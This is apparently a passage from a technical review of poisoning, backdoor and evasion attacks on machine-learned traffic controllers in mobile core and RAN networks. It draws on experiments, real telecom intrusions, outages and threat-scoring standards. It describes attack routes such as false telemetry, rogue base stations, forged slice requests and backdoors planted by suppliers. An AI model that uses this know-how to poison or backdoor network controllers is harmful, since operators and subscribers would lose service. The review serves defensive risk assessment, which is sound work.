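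An attacker who controls half the sample could fake retransmissions to make Blink send traffic along a worse path, or one where the attacker can observe it. The experiment measured only the capture of the sample, not the misrouting expected to follow. The attacker needs no access to the router beyond being able to send packets through it.

The same arithmetic could apply to poisoning. If an operator trained a controller on flows sampled this way, someone who sent 5% of the traffic could supply half of the training data.

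The paper also covers PCC, a protocol that adjusts a computer's sending rate based on measured performance. An attacker who manipulates packets in transit can make PCC's throughput oscillate. Systems that choose paths by measured delay have a related weakness, because anyone who controls a link can delay packets and push traffic onto other paths. In a mobile network, that attacker would need to control something such as a microwave link or a backhaul router.

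### Worst cases found by search

Operators of long-distance networks use traffic engineering software to divide traffic among the available paths. *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (2023) presents DOTE, a neural network that learns to do this from past traffic demands. Once trained, it needs only a few matrix multiplications to decide how to route traffic. Long-distance networks resemble the long-distance links of a mobile core, although these studies did not test a mobile core.

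Namyar, Schapira and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, used an automated search to find traffic on which one learned traffic-engineering system performed six times worse than the best possible routing. If performance were measured by the load on the busiest link, for example, that link could be 90% full when the best routing would have kept every link at or below 15%. The search was meant to help operators find such problems before they deploy a system.

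*MetaEase*, a similar tool for conventional software, describes the task as

$$I^\star = \arg\max_{I} \; \big[\text{Benchmark}(I) - \text{Heuristic}(I)\big]$$

Here $I$ is the full set of traffic demands, the benchmark is the best achievable result for those demands, and the heuristic is the software under test. The search adjusts the demands step by step to widen the gap. Its starting point can greatly affect the result. In a four-node example, a basic search found no gap from four random starting points but a large one from a carefully chosen fifth.

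A backdoor would be especially easy to miss with a search guided by small changes in the output. In the two-input controller described earlier, the backdoor doesn't affect the output outside the small trigger region, so such a search would find that region only by chance. Formal verification avoids this problem because it covers a whole range of inputs at once.

The sixfold gap reflects a weakness in a system, not the result of an attack. A search can set every demand in the network freely. A network with 20 sites has 380 demands, one for each ordered pair of sites, and an attacker with a few compromised servers could raise some of them but would find it hard to lower any. The true worst case may also be worse than sixfold, because a search of this kind is not certain to find it. To estimate the danger from an attacker, the search would have to consider only changes the attacker could make,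 as Miermont and colleagues did for a single cell.

Rule-based systems can also perform poorly on some inputs. According to *MetaEase*, a rule-based method that Microsoft once used in its long-distance network fell 30% short of the best routing for some demands. Learned systems can do badly even without an attacker or a deliberate search for bad inputs. *GATE* (2026) reports that DOTE and another learned system, Teal, carried only 78% and 77% of the maximum possible traffic in a difficult configuration. In *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025), DOTE kept up with a competing method on ordinary demands but fell behind on those least like its training data. An operator investigating a poor routing decision could therefore attribute it to an ordinary failure, even if someone had tampered with the model.

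### A cell that exaggerates its own performance

When operators share a radio access network, one operator may pay another to serve its customers, which gives each an incentive to attract more phones. In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) studied an operator that attracts phones by falsifying a cell's performance reports. They connected a simulated network of six cells and 50 moving phones to real open RAN control software. This software picks out phones with unusual service quality, predicts the quality each would get from neighbouring cells, and decides whether to switch them to another cell.

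The attacker controls only one cell's reports but knows how the steering works and trains a copy of the quality predictor. The attacker uses the copy to find small changes to the reports that raise the cell's predicted quality.

The malicious cell served 10.61 phones on average, up from 4.27 without the attack. This is an increase of 148.5%. The paper describes it as 248.5% more, but that figure is the ratio of the two averages. One neighbouring cell's average fell from 14.34 phones to 8.21. With two malicious cells, the same neighbour lost half its phones.

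Under the failure modes defined earlier, this is misrouting that leads to an unfair allocation between operators. The results give the number of phones but not how much their service deteriorated. A similar attack is conceivable in the core if a partner company runs some of the UPFs. The partner could report falsely low load and delay to attract sessions that another server would handle better.

Aizikovich and colleagues classify the attack as evasion, but it may also involve poisoning. The predictor fits a small statistical model for each neighbouring cell before it makes a forecast. If it fits that model to recent reports, the false reports serve as both training data and input. The experiment did not separate the two effects.

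The researchers also built a detector that learns to compress and reconstruct honest reports, using information from the other cells as context, and raises an alarm when it reconstructs a report poorly. In the test, it caught all the false reports, 95.8% of its alarms were correct, and its accuracy was 99.2%. These figures imply that it flagged about 1% of honest reports, and that roughly 18% of the test reports were false. In a network where only one report in 1,000 was false, it would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. Requiring several suspicious reports in a row before raising an alarm eliminated the false alarms in the test. The attacker in these tests did not try to avoid the detector.

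### Forged slice requests

An attacker can also change what users appear to request. Xu, Loscri and Rouvoy (2025), in *Integrity Under Siege*, tested this without a learned controller. They put a rogue base station between simulated phones and an open-source 5G core, and it changed the network slice that each phone requested when it registered.

In the least conspicuous version, the rogue station deleted the part of the request that named a broadband slice. The core assigned the default slice and logged no error, as it does whenever a request names no slice. Other phones could end up on a slice with 50 Mbit/s instead of 1 Gbit/s. That 95% loss follows from the limits the researchers had set for each slice.

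The most damaging version sent a crowd of phones to one slice. Each phone streamed video at 25 Mbit/s, so the 1 Gbit/s slice had room for 40. With 40 phones, the processor of the slice's UPF was about 80% busy. With 100 phones, each received roughly 10 Mbit/s and about 60% of packets were lost. This matches the slice's capacity, since 100 phones need 2.5 Gbit/s and the slice could carry only 40% of that. Any customers who belonged on the slice would have suffered along with the redirected ones.

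Although the experiment is good evidence of what forged requests would do to a core network, it is weak evidence that an outsider could forge them. The operator must leave the registration messages unencrypted, which the standards allow and some commercial networks have done. The attacker must also forge the check that protects the messages from alteration. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the values used to calculate the key for this check are public, but the calculation starts from two secret keys, and the paper does not show how an attacker would obtain these.

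A learned controller could prolong the effects. The UPFs would count the redirected traffic correctly, so a forecaster trained on those counts would learn to predict high demand on the crowded slice and low demand on the slices the phones had left. After the attack stopped, the controller might over-provision the crowded slice and under-provision the others until new data corrected the forecasts. As with the junk traffic in the Abilene experiments, checking that the telemetry is accurate would not help.

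### When false inputs become training data

Miermont and colleagues tested whether an evasion attack becomes a poisoning attack when the operator retrains. They trained new forecasters on traffic altered by their attack and others on clean data, then compared the two on clean traffic from Milan. The table shows how much training on the altered traffic raised the average cost. The columns differ in how well the attacker could predict the next load when choosing whether to add or remove traffic.

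| Size of each change, as a share of peak traffic | Random choice | Poor estimates | Good estimates | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10% | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| 20% | +0.25 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Attacks that worked better against the running model did less harm to the next one. The researchers suggest that well-chosen changes follow a regular pattern, which a new model can learn without losing much accuracy on clean traffic. Random changes are closer to noise, and the model learns less about real demand from them.

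In Zheng and Li's poisoning experiments, by contrast, random changes did less damage than carefully chosen ones. This is probably because their attackers searched for changes that would harm a model trained on the data, while the attackers here tried to spoil the next forecast. An operator therefore can't judge the risk of poisoning from how well an evasion attack works, or assume that stored false inputs are harmless because the best attack did little damage in this test.

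The new models in this test also trained only on altered traffic, a poisoning rate of 100%. With a two-month training window, an attacker would have to interfere with the cell's traffic in every interval for two months to match that. The test does not show what a week of interference would do, or whether the damage would build up over several rounds of retraining.

None of the experiments in this group trained a controller on the false inputs, except possibly *Rogue Cell*, whose predictor may have been refitted on them. None planted a backdoor, so they show only that some attackers could deliver a trigger. They did not test whether a trigger made of ordinary traffic would survive the noise from other users long enough to activate a backdoor in a core or backhaul controller.

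## Evidence from operating networks: intrusions, corrupted inputs and outages

Break-ins at real operators show how much access intruders have actually gained, which researchers choose for themselves in experiments. Accidental outages show what happens when a controller acts on wrong data or a core network fails. The incidents below are indirect evidence of whether poisoning or backdooring an operator's traffic controller is feasible and how much harm it might do. None is a confirmed case of such an attack, and several happened outside mobile networks.

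### Software that already acts on its own

It is unclear how many operators let a trained model change capacity or routes in the core or backhaul without a person's approval. 3GPP's specifications leave the use of an NWDAF forecast up to each network function, so they don't show which automatic actions operators have switched on. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecoms regulator, lists AI in network automation among several trends, some of which Canadian operators were adopting, but this is too general to show what any model may do by itself.

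Conventional software acts without waiting for approval. In June 2023, automation at a cloud provider, apparently Microsoft, wrongly classified links in the provider's West Europe region as faulty and shut them down. According to the provider's preliminary statement, which Userlane (2023) reposted, the loss of so many links caused congestion, and the incident lasted nearly five hours. Engineers restored the links and stopped the automation from removing them again. A learned controller with the same authority could do similar damage if someone falsified the link measurements it received.

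### Intruders in telecom networks

An attacker who breaks into a network can poison a model only by changing data it will train on or by gaining access to the model itself. The table compares three intrusions and one research project by that standard.

| Case | Part of the network | Could they read data? | Could they alter data? | Did they reach training systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon | Backbone and provider edge routers | Yes | They altered routers; false telemetry is a possible further step | Unknown |
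| SK Telecom | Operator's servers, including subscriber data | Yes | Probably, on infected servers | Unknown |
| KT's rogue base stations | RAN, with a route into the internal network | Yes | Possibly, for traffic passing through them | Unknown |
| Satellite study | Backhaul | Yes, in one direction | No, the researchers only listened | No |

In August 2025, three US agencies and their foreign partners issued a joint advisory, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (CISA, NSA and FBI, 2025). It describes intruders who target the large backbone routers of major telecoms providers and the provider edge routers that connect providers to their customers. According to CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, this activity overlaps with that of a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that security companies call Salt Typhoon. The advisory is based on investigations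 in several countries up to July 2025. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) adds that the intruders used trusted connections between providers to get in and often modified routers to keep long-term access.

Routers produce many of the load and loss figures that a traffic controller receives. Someone who can reconfigure a router may be able to change the figures it reports, or to reroute real traffic so that accurate counters record a misleading load. The campaign's known purpose was espionage, and the intruders are not known to have used their access in this way.

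An intrusion that began in August 2021 at the South Korean operator SK Telecom led to the theft of SIM data tied to about 27 million subscriber identities. Government investigators checked all 42,605 company servers and found 33 types of malware, according to the news report *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach*. Of these, 27 were variants of BPFDoor.

BPFDoor is a backdoor in the older sense, a hidden way into a server, and involves no machine learning. It inspects packets arriving at the server and stays dormant until one carries a particular pattern, then connects to the attacker. Ericsson's *How to catch BPFDoor before it strikes* describes an intrusion at an unnamed Asian operator in which BPFDoor infected servers in the 4G core, including the one that holds subscribers' credentials.

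Ericsson gives a plausible explanation of why operators miss such malware, although it sells a product for detecting it. Core network functions often run on customised operating systems and must be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Operators therefore hesitate to install general security software that might slow these functions down.

BPFDoor needs high privileges to run, so intruders who used it could probably have changed files as well as copied them. That access would be enough for data poisoning on a server that stored traffic records. If the server stored trained models, the intruders could replace one with a backdoored copy without poisoning any data.

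### A year of rogue base stations

Attackers entered the network of KT, another South Korean operator, through the RAN. PIPC (2026), the country's data protection regulator, found that they had extracted credentials from KT's femtocells (small base stations for homes and businesses) and put these into rogue femtocells. The credentials stayed valid for ten years, and KT's system accepted connections from foreign addresses and other operators' networks. Some routes also bypassed the servers that managed the femtocells.

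The rogue stations had access to KT's internal network from October 2024 to September 2025. They intercepted calls and text messages containing payment codes, which the attackers used to defraud 368 subscribers of about 240 million won. KT discovered the problem after customers complained.

The poisoning attack with fake base stations described earlier works only if the operator's training server accepts stations that the operator never installed. KT's network accepted such stations for nearly a year. A station that connects to a network doesn't automatically join its training, but the case shows that authentication by stored credentials can fail for a long time. If an operator's analytics also used data from every connected station without further checks, a rogue station could report false load without attacking any server.

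### Unencrypted backhaul by satellite

Some remote base stations connect to the core by satellite. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Look Up*, pointed a consumer satellite dish in California at 39 satellites and found unencrypted internet traffic, some of it mobile backhaul, on half of the links they studied. In nine hours of T-Mobile traffic, they saw 2,711 users' phone numbers, along with the contents of calls and text messages. A 30-minute recording of AT&T Mexico's backhaul contained 710 phone numbers, and the signalling exposed secret security keys. T-Mobile quickly turned on encryption after the researchers told the company.

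The researchers received only the signals that travel from a central hub to remote sites, because the return beam covers a much smaller area. A remote base station's load reports would travel on the return beam, so the study doesn't show that an outsider can read them, let alone change them.

Eavesdropping could still help an attacker plan. In Miermont and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had to estimate a cell's load before deciding whether to add or remove traffic. Someone who can receive a backhaul link's signal can measure much of that load directly and learn when the cell is busiest.

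Zhang and colleagues also found unencrypted call signalling on a backup link that a customer of an Alaskan telecoms company used only while the main link was down. An attack that misrouted traffic onto an unencrypted backup link would expose that traffic to eavesdroppers. An operator who judged the controller only by capacity and delay would miss this harm.

### Why poisoning could go unreported

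The Korean cases show why a lack of reported poisoning is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. SK Telecom found malware on its servers in February 2022 and failed to report it, according to LatestLY's *SK Telecom To Be Fined by South Korean Government*. SC Media's *Almost 27M SK Telecom SIM records compromised* (2025) reports that when the government published interim findings in 2025, it was still unknown whether data had leaked between June 2022 and December 2024.

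KT learned in March 2024 that malware had infected some of its servers, did not report it, and later deleted logs from ten of them. PIPC could not establish what happened on 38 infected servers because the relevant network logs were unavailable. A wider government investigation found 103 types of malware on 94 KT servers, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Liable for Penalty Fee Waiver Due to Security Lapses*. A third operator, LG Uplus, reinstalled the operating systems of some affected servers and decommissioned others before the regulator could examine them.

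Investigators who cannot tell whether names and phone numbers left a server will probably struggle to tell whether someone lowered last spring's load readings. They may not even check, because a data protection regulator looks for leaked personal data, which does not include traffic totals for a backhaul link. Fraud victims complained to KT, but no customer would complain about an unused UPF running all night.

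The absence of reports could also mean that there have been few attacks, or few learned controllers worth attacking. The public record is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### When a controller works correctly on wrong data

The closest evidence on corrupted inputs comes from a large cloud provider's wide-area network, which connects distant data centres. This network resembles the long-distance links of a mobile core, but its central controller is conventional software. *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) examines every major outage in the network over five years. Wrong inputs to the controller were the most common cause and were involved in over a third of the outages.

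The researchers do not name the provider. However, the follow-up study, *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), cites a Google Cloud incident report for the outage it describes in most detail, and five of its seven authors work at Google.

That outage began with an update to the programs that collect measurements from routers in each region. A timing bug in the update caused some programs to map their region's links before every router had responded. Another program combined the regional maps into a global map that omitted about a third of the network's capacity, and the controller planned traffic using that map.

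Suppose a network can carry 90 units of traffic and users want to send 70. If the controller's map shows only two thirds of the capacity, the controller plans for 60 units and holds back 10, leaving a third of the network idle. In the real outage, the incomplete map led to throttled traffic and congestion. The controller's calculation was correct for the map it received, so testing the controller would not have revealed the fault.

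The controller checked its inputs and would have rejected an empty map or one in which a whole region had no capacity, but this map passed because every region still had some. IsDown's *Multiple services are being impacted globally within Google Cloud* (2023), a copy of a notice with the same title as the incident report, records about an hour of disruption to computing, networking and data services.

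Other faults gave the controller wrong information. A bug in the software that measures demand left out part of the traffic, so the controller chose routes without allowing for it, which caused severe congestion. In another outage, the controller's map included the capacity of a router that engineers had taken out of service. A bug also made a router send some measurements twice, and one copy wrongly showed that no packets had arrived, so the control software stopped using links that worked.

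These faults caused under-provisioning and misrouting without any learned model. They support the concern about false telemetry, because a controller that does not check its inputs will act on a false value whether a bug or an attacker produced it. They do not show whether a trained model would be more or less sensitive to false values than the software in these outages.

### Three days of doubled demand

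Krentsel and colleagues also observed a fault as it happened, during a four-week trial of their checking system on the same network. A new software release counted every demand measurement twice in one copy of the database. The demand figures in that copy were double their true values for most of three days before someone noticed and reversed the release.

Existing checks missed the error. The live controller used a different copy of the data and was unaffected, but some capacity planning systems used the faulty copy. Those systems plan over longer periods and run less often, so the error lasted for days. A controller acting every five minutes would probably have revealed it sooner.

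Training is also infrequent, so the same fault could easily enter a training set. Three days are 5% of the two-month window in the earlier backhaul example. If true demand is a steady 6 Gbit/s and 5% of the records show 12, a forecaster trained with squared loss predicts 6.3 Gbit/s, which wastes a little capacity. A forecaster that learns the 95th percentile is at the threshold between predicting 6 and 12 Gbit/s. If the fault lasted four days, 6.7% of the records would be false and its forecast would jump to 12. The model could stay distorted until the next retraining even if the operator corrected the database.

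### A faulty file for a machine-learning module

Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that involved a trained model. The model gives each request a score that indicates whether a person or an automated program sent it, and customers can write rules that block requests based on the score. The software reads which traits of a request the model uses from a feature file, which Cloudflare generates every five minutes and sends to its whole network.

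At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the feature file then began to return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). About 60 features were in use and the software allowed at most 200, but the faulty file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although going from about 60 features to more than 200 would more than triple the count.

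The same file crashed the module on Cloudflare's newer software, and visitors saw error pages. On the older software, requests still went through, but every one received a score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked automated traffic would have turned away many real visitors.

The second failure is closer to what poisoning might do to a network controller, because the model's output was wrong and an ordinary rule acted on it. Engineers may not notice such an error as readily as a crash. In a mobile core, the equivalent would be a model forecasting zero traffic and a rule then shutting down UPFs.

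An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Cloudflare's report puts its start at 11:20 in one place and 11:28 in another. Engineers took until about 13:37 to find the cause. The database change was still spreading through a cluster of machines, so Cloudflare's systems sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence.

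Recovery was quick once they knew the cause. They stopped producing new files, distributed an older one and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, about three hours after the outage began, and all services had recovered by 17:06. In between, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard for most of an hour.

The incident did not change the model's training, but it shows how fast a fault can spread when one system supplies a whole network. The model copies in Jeon and Pack's design for the mobile core carry the same risk.

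### The failure of a national core without machine learning

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and fixed-line services across the country. The outage affected more than 12 million customers. The mobile core and the fixed-line service both needed the same central routers to work.

At 4:43 a.m., during the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade, Rogers staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information certain routers passed on. The information flooded the central routers, which had no protection against such an overload, and they began to fail within two minutes. According to Xona Partners, the outage lasted about 26 hours, with services returning gradually.

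Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Engineers normally reached the routers through a management network, but that network relied on the routers that had failed. Many staff also lost phone and internet service because they were Rogers customers. The company had to send people to remote sites and supply them with SIM cards from other operators. Engineers had made several changes that night and did not know which one to reverse.

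After finding the fault, Rogers limited how fast phones could register, because millions of phones reconnecting at once might have overloaded the mobile core again. While the core was down, the base stations had kept transmitting, so many phones did not switch to another operator's network for emergency calls.

A poisoned slice controller would be unlikely to cause a failure on this scale, because it has no authority to delete routing filters. The outage is better evidence of the damage that could result if operators give a learned controller power over routing throughout the core. It also suggests that operators should be able to reach and override such a controller without using the network it controls.

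Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk. After the earlier phases succeeded, an algorithm lowered the rating to low for the sixth phase, so the change did not require laboratory tests or senior approval. A backdoored controller would build up a similar record of success until its trigger appeared, and an operator who relaxed checks after five months without problems would be treating the backdoor's dormancy as evidence of safety.

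### How a deliberate fault would differ

In the Cloudflare and Rogers outages, the damage began within half an hour of an engineer's change, so investigators could start with recent changes, though they took hours to find the right one. An attacker could install a backdoored model months before triggering it during a crowded event. Engineers who searched that day's changes would find nothing relevant or blame a harmless one. Both companies initially suspected an attack when the cause was an accident. With a poisoned controller, it seems more likely that engineers would mistake an attack for an accident, because bad forecasts are common.

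Accidents also tend to produce large errors, such as a missing third of capacity or doubled demand, but an attacker could choose a smaller one. On a healthy network, Krentsel and colleagues found that the load they calculated from reported demand was within 5.6% of the measured load on three quarters of the links, but differed by more than 15% on one link in twenty. A reading 5% too low would therefore look normal on many links.

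A forecast that is 5% too low leaves a link short of capacity even if the operator adds a 5% margin. Comparing many links at once makes small errors easier to find. In simulations, one checking system detected every case in which at least 5% of total demand was missing, but only 74% of cases in which 2–3% was missing.

That kind of comparison works because independent measurements rarely go wrong together. The provider's routers report whether links are up, how many bytes cross them and where packets should go next. In five years of major outages, the researchers found no case of bugs affecting more than one of these three kinds of report at once. However, an intruder who controls a router might falsify all three so that they agree.

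However, an attacker can affect less of a network than an accident does. The faulty map and the faulty feature file came from central systems and affected whole networks. Someone who had compromised a single router or femtocell would influence only a small part of the data, unless they also gained access to the system that combines it.

Recovery might be the hardest part. Cloudflare restored an older file that it knew to be good, and the cloud provider reversed a software release, but after slow poisoning the operator may not know which model is clean. Intruders were in SK Telecom's network for more than three and a half years, and a forecaster with a two-month training window replaces all of its data about six times a year. If such intruders had been altering traffic records, every model and training set from that period would be suspect. A model from before the intrusion would be safer,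 but its forecasts would be based on traffic nearly four years old.

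## Threat analyses, standards and laws

Operators have to choose safeguards before anyone has tried most of these attacks on a real network. To help them choose, a threat analysis lists who might attack, what access and effort each attack needs and how much harm it could do, then ranks the attacks. The rankings are expert judgements, and experiments support some better than others. Most published analyses concern the RAN.

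### How two analyses calculate risk

In its *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), the O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry group that writes specifications for open RAN, rates each threat's severity and likelihood from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two to get the risk. Risk scores of 1 or 2 are low, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high. Likelihood depends on factors such as how many interfaces are exposed, whether security requirements exist and where an attack can start. On that last factor, an attack from the internet rates 3, while one that needs administrator privileges rates 1.

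All 37 AI threats in the grid have a severity of 3, so they differ only in likelihood. Seventeen are rated high and 20 medium. The stated reason for giving the poisoning threats the top severity is a major change in how the AI system functions. A rating based on that change is a poor measure of lost capacity, which depends on what acts on the model's output.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, by Habler, Bitton and colleagues, offers a finer scale:

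$$\text{risk} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{impact} \times \text{likelihood}$$

Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the attack worked in earlier research. Impact depends on what the model does. To estimate likelihood, the analyst lists the kinds of access and knowledge the attack needs, scores from 0 to 1 how easily the attacker could get each one, and averages the scores. For example, a phone owner who wants to manipulate the phone's own signals scores 0.8.

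Averaging the scores can mislead, because an attack fails if even one requirement cannot be met. Suppose an attack needs both false training data, which scores 0.9, and a copy of the model, which scores 0. The average is 0.45 although the attack is impossible, whereas multiplying the two scores would give 0.

### Six attacker positions

The two analyses name attackers mainly by role, such as application developer or hardware provider. The table regroups them by position and adds what each could reach in the core or backhaul.

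| Position | What the attacker can change in the RAN | Equivalent in the core or backhaul |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber device | Its own signals and traffic | Its small share of the traffic on a link or UPF |
| Base station | Its reports of load and quality, and its updates in joint training | One of many inputs to a regional total |
| Link | Measurements and models in transit | Reports from UPFs and routers, and models sent between NWDAFs |
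| Data store | Stored measurements, labels and test data | The core's data repository |
| Model supplier | Training data, training process and finished model | The same |
| Insider | Whatever the person's account can reach, including stored data and models | The same, and possibly the rule that turns forecasts into capacity |

One attacker can hold several positions at once, as the intruders on SK Telecom's servers may have done. An insider or supplier can pose a threat without being malicious. Habler and colleagues point out that an outsider can compromise a developer's software and reach the operator through it. How far the attack spreads depends on what the developer supplies. Someone who controls one application can alter only that application, but a company that provides the servers or software platform could alter every model running on them.

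An attacker with access to the data store can also corrupt the data used to test a new controller before it is accepted. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) describes a separate O-RAN ALLIANCE report on threats to xApps, which include poisoned test data and altered models. An operator who tests a controller on poisoned data may approve a bad model or reject a good one.

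The core also concentrates data at another point, which an analysis of the RAN would miss. According to Jeon and Pack, an optional function can coordinate data collection for several NWDAFs and combine and summarise measurements before passing them on. An attacker who controlled that function could falsify data from many sources without tampering with the sources or the store.

Suppliers face the weakest checks. In *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025) find gaps in current guidance on how operators should buy and install third-party applications and models, and what permissions to give them. They criticise an earlier survey for omitting possible checks on opaque models, such as benchmark datasets, records of how the supplier trained the model, and reproducible builds.

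### Where poisoning ranks high, and whether experiments agree

The O-RAN ALLIANCE classifies data poisoning attacks by how much the attacker knows. In the simplest version, the attacker controls a data source and knows only what kinds of inputs and outputs the model has. In the most informed version, the attacker knows the algorithm and its settings and poisons the model slowly to avoid detection. All versions have a high score of 6.

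Zheng and Li's experiments on RAN traffic support the claim that an attacker can do damage without knowing the model, but their attackers controlled a fifth of the cells, much more than one compromised source.

The grid also scores similar threats inconsistently. "Training data control", in which an attacker inserts or modifies training samples, is almost the same as simple data poisoning but scores only 3. The O-RAN ALLIANCE judged that this threat needs "high sophistication", whereas poisoning needs "sophistication". The likelihood scale does not include sophistication among its factors, so readers cannot check either judgement.

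Because of the same wording, most backdoors score 3, or medium, including a model infected by a supplier and a trigger inserted into a model's parameters. But editing the parameters file to change a model's predictions scores 6. Vyas and colleagues planted backdoors in game-playing models with that kind of edit, so their attack would fit both the trigger entry and the file-editing entry.

The experiments suggest that a score of 3 is too low for a backdoor planted by a supplier. Lacava and colleagues backdoored their RAN slice controller with a published method, and a vendor who controls training doesn't need much more sophistication than that. The O-RAN ALLIANCE also follows a zero-trust approach, which assumes that an attacker may already be inside the network, and it sets a minimum likelihood of 2 in its description of that approach. With that minimum, backdoors would score 6 as well.

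A low likelihood rating is easier to defend for an attacker who can only feed false measurements into someone else's training, because none of the experiments on network controllers has shown that such an attacker can plant a working backdoor. A single score for all attacker positions hides this difference, which matters to an operator deciding whether to spend money on checking suppliers or telemetry.

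Habler and colleagues applied their formula to attacks by malicious phones on traffic steering in the RAN. Poisoning by an attacker with full knowledge of the model ranked first, with a score of 7.90. They rated its impact very high because a corrupted model could wrongly estimate every phone's service quality. They rated the training data very easy to compromise because the network collects it from phones that anyone can buy.

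That ranking depends on a generous assumption, because the top-ranked attack requires access to the training data and exact knowledge of the model. Elsewhere in the same analysis, a phone can manipulate only its own data, knows only the general task and sees only which cell it ends up on. The steering example supplies the knowledge of the model by supposing that the attacker can download it, because open RAN software is public. That assumption would not hold for an operator that trains a private model on its own traffic, although the attacker could still train a substitute.

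The researchers described the poisoning attack but did not run it. They instead ran an evasion attack on recorded data, which made a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) classify an excellent signal as poor. The closest test of the poisoning route is Miermont and colleagues' retraining experiment, in which well-chosen false inputs did limited harm to the retrained model and random ones did more. That result gives some support to the concern about retraining, but not to putting phones at the top of the list.

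The answers would change again for a backhaul forecaster. A few phones barely affect a total over hundreds of base stations, so manipulating the data would go from "easy" to much harder for a subscriber. The labels would be easier to corrupt, because they are load readings and false telemetry corrupts them directly. In the steering example, experts' rules set the labels, which Habler and colleagues rated very hard to manipulate. The data store and the insider would probably rank highest.

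These scores can also become outdated. The December 2024 version of the O-RAN grid bases two of its high scores partly on the lack of security requirements for training data, trained models and predictions. However, a security update from the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) lists requirements to protect AI among its achievements of 2024. The grid may not yet reflect those requirements, so an operator should check the current ones before copying a score.

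### Studies of the core and of model sharing

3GPP's security studies describe problems and possible solutions but do not score the risks. 3GPP's *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022) lists robustness against data poisoning as a key issue, but it concerns the RAN and is a draft that 3GPP's member organisations had not approved.

A companion study, *Study on security aspects of enablers for Network Automation for 5G*, deals with the NWDAF and is therefore closer to the core. Its topics include protecting models that NWDAFs store and share, and deciding which NWDAFs may join a federated learning group. These controls would make it harder to swap a stored model for a backdoored one, or to join the training with a fake participant. They would not stop an authorised NWDAF from sharing a model it had trained on false load readings, because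 the model would be intact and come from the right sender.

ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) compares three ways to send a trained model to a phone from the core or from an outside company. The network's signalling channel protects the model against tampering and leaves the operator in control, but large models could crowd out signalling traffic. An ordinary data connection has more capacity, but the operator cannot inspect a model that an outside company has encrypted end to end. The third method uses the signalling channel to set up encryption keys and the data connection to carry the model. All three protect the model from an attacker on the link, but they do not address a dishonest supplier.

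ETSI also lists attacks for each use of AI in a telecom network, without ranking them. The entry closest to a resource controller is a poisoned load balancer in the RAN that overloads particular cells when a trigger appears. For poisoned models that diagnose network faults, ETSI recommends training on adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to mislead a model. This is an odd remedy for poisoning, because it mainly teaches a model to resist such inputs and leaves the false training records in place.

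### Which documents are binding

Most of these documents are advisory. The O-RAN ALLIANCE reclassified its threat analysis from a specification to a report because the analysis contains no requirements. ETSI and the North American standards body ATIS published it in 2025 along with three of the alliance's security specifications (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026), but this did not make it compulsory. The ETSI edition, *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), is version 3, two versions older than the one containing the scores above.

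The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is also voluntary. It gives operators, suppliers and regulators common names for attacks, which helps when a contract must specify what a supplier has to test for. It does not estimate how likely any attack is on a mobile network.

ETSI's general standard for securing AI, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), sets out 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. Its requirements bind a company only if a law or contract refers to them, or if the company claims to comply. Under one requirement, developers should treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. It is unclear how this applies to a forecasting model that retrains every night, because no single update looks major, yet slow poisoning works through such updates.

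The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the exception, because it is law.

| Document | Status | Part of the network |
|---|---|---|
| O-RAN ALLIANCE threat analysis | Advice | RAN |
| Habler and colleagues | Research | RAN |
| 3GPP draft study of 2022 | Unapproved draft | RAN |
| 3GPP network automation study | Study, not binding | Core |
| ETSI telecom report | Advice | RAN and core |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary guidance | Any AI system |
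| ETSI baseline standard | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Any AI system |
| EU AI Act | Law in the EU | Any part, if the controller counts as high-risk |

None of these documents deals specifically with a learned controller for backhaul.

### Is a traffic controller a "safety component"?

The AI Act's main technical duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act's recitals define that infrastructure by reference to an EU directive on critical services, whose list includes providers of public communications networks. A mobile operator's core and backhaul therefore seem to qualify, but it is much less clear whether the controller is a safety component.

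On the narrow reading, a learned network controller is usually not a safety component. The recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Their examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A model that sizes network slices to save money does not protect anything in this sense. Oddly, this reading means that the more a network depends on a controller to function, the less the controller resembles a safety component.

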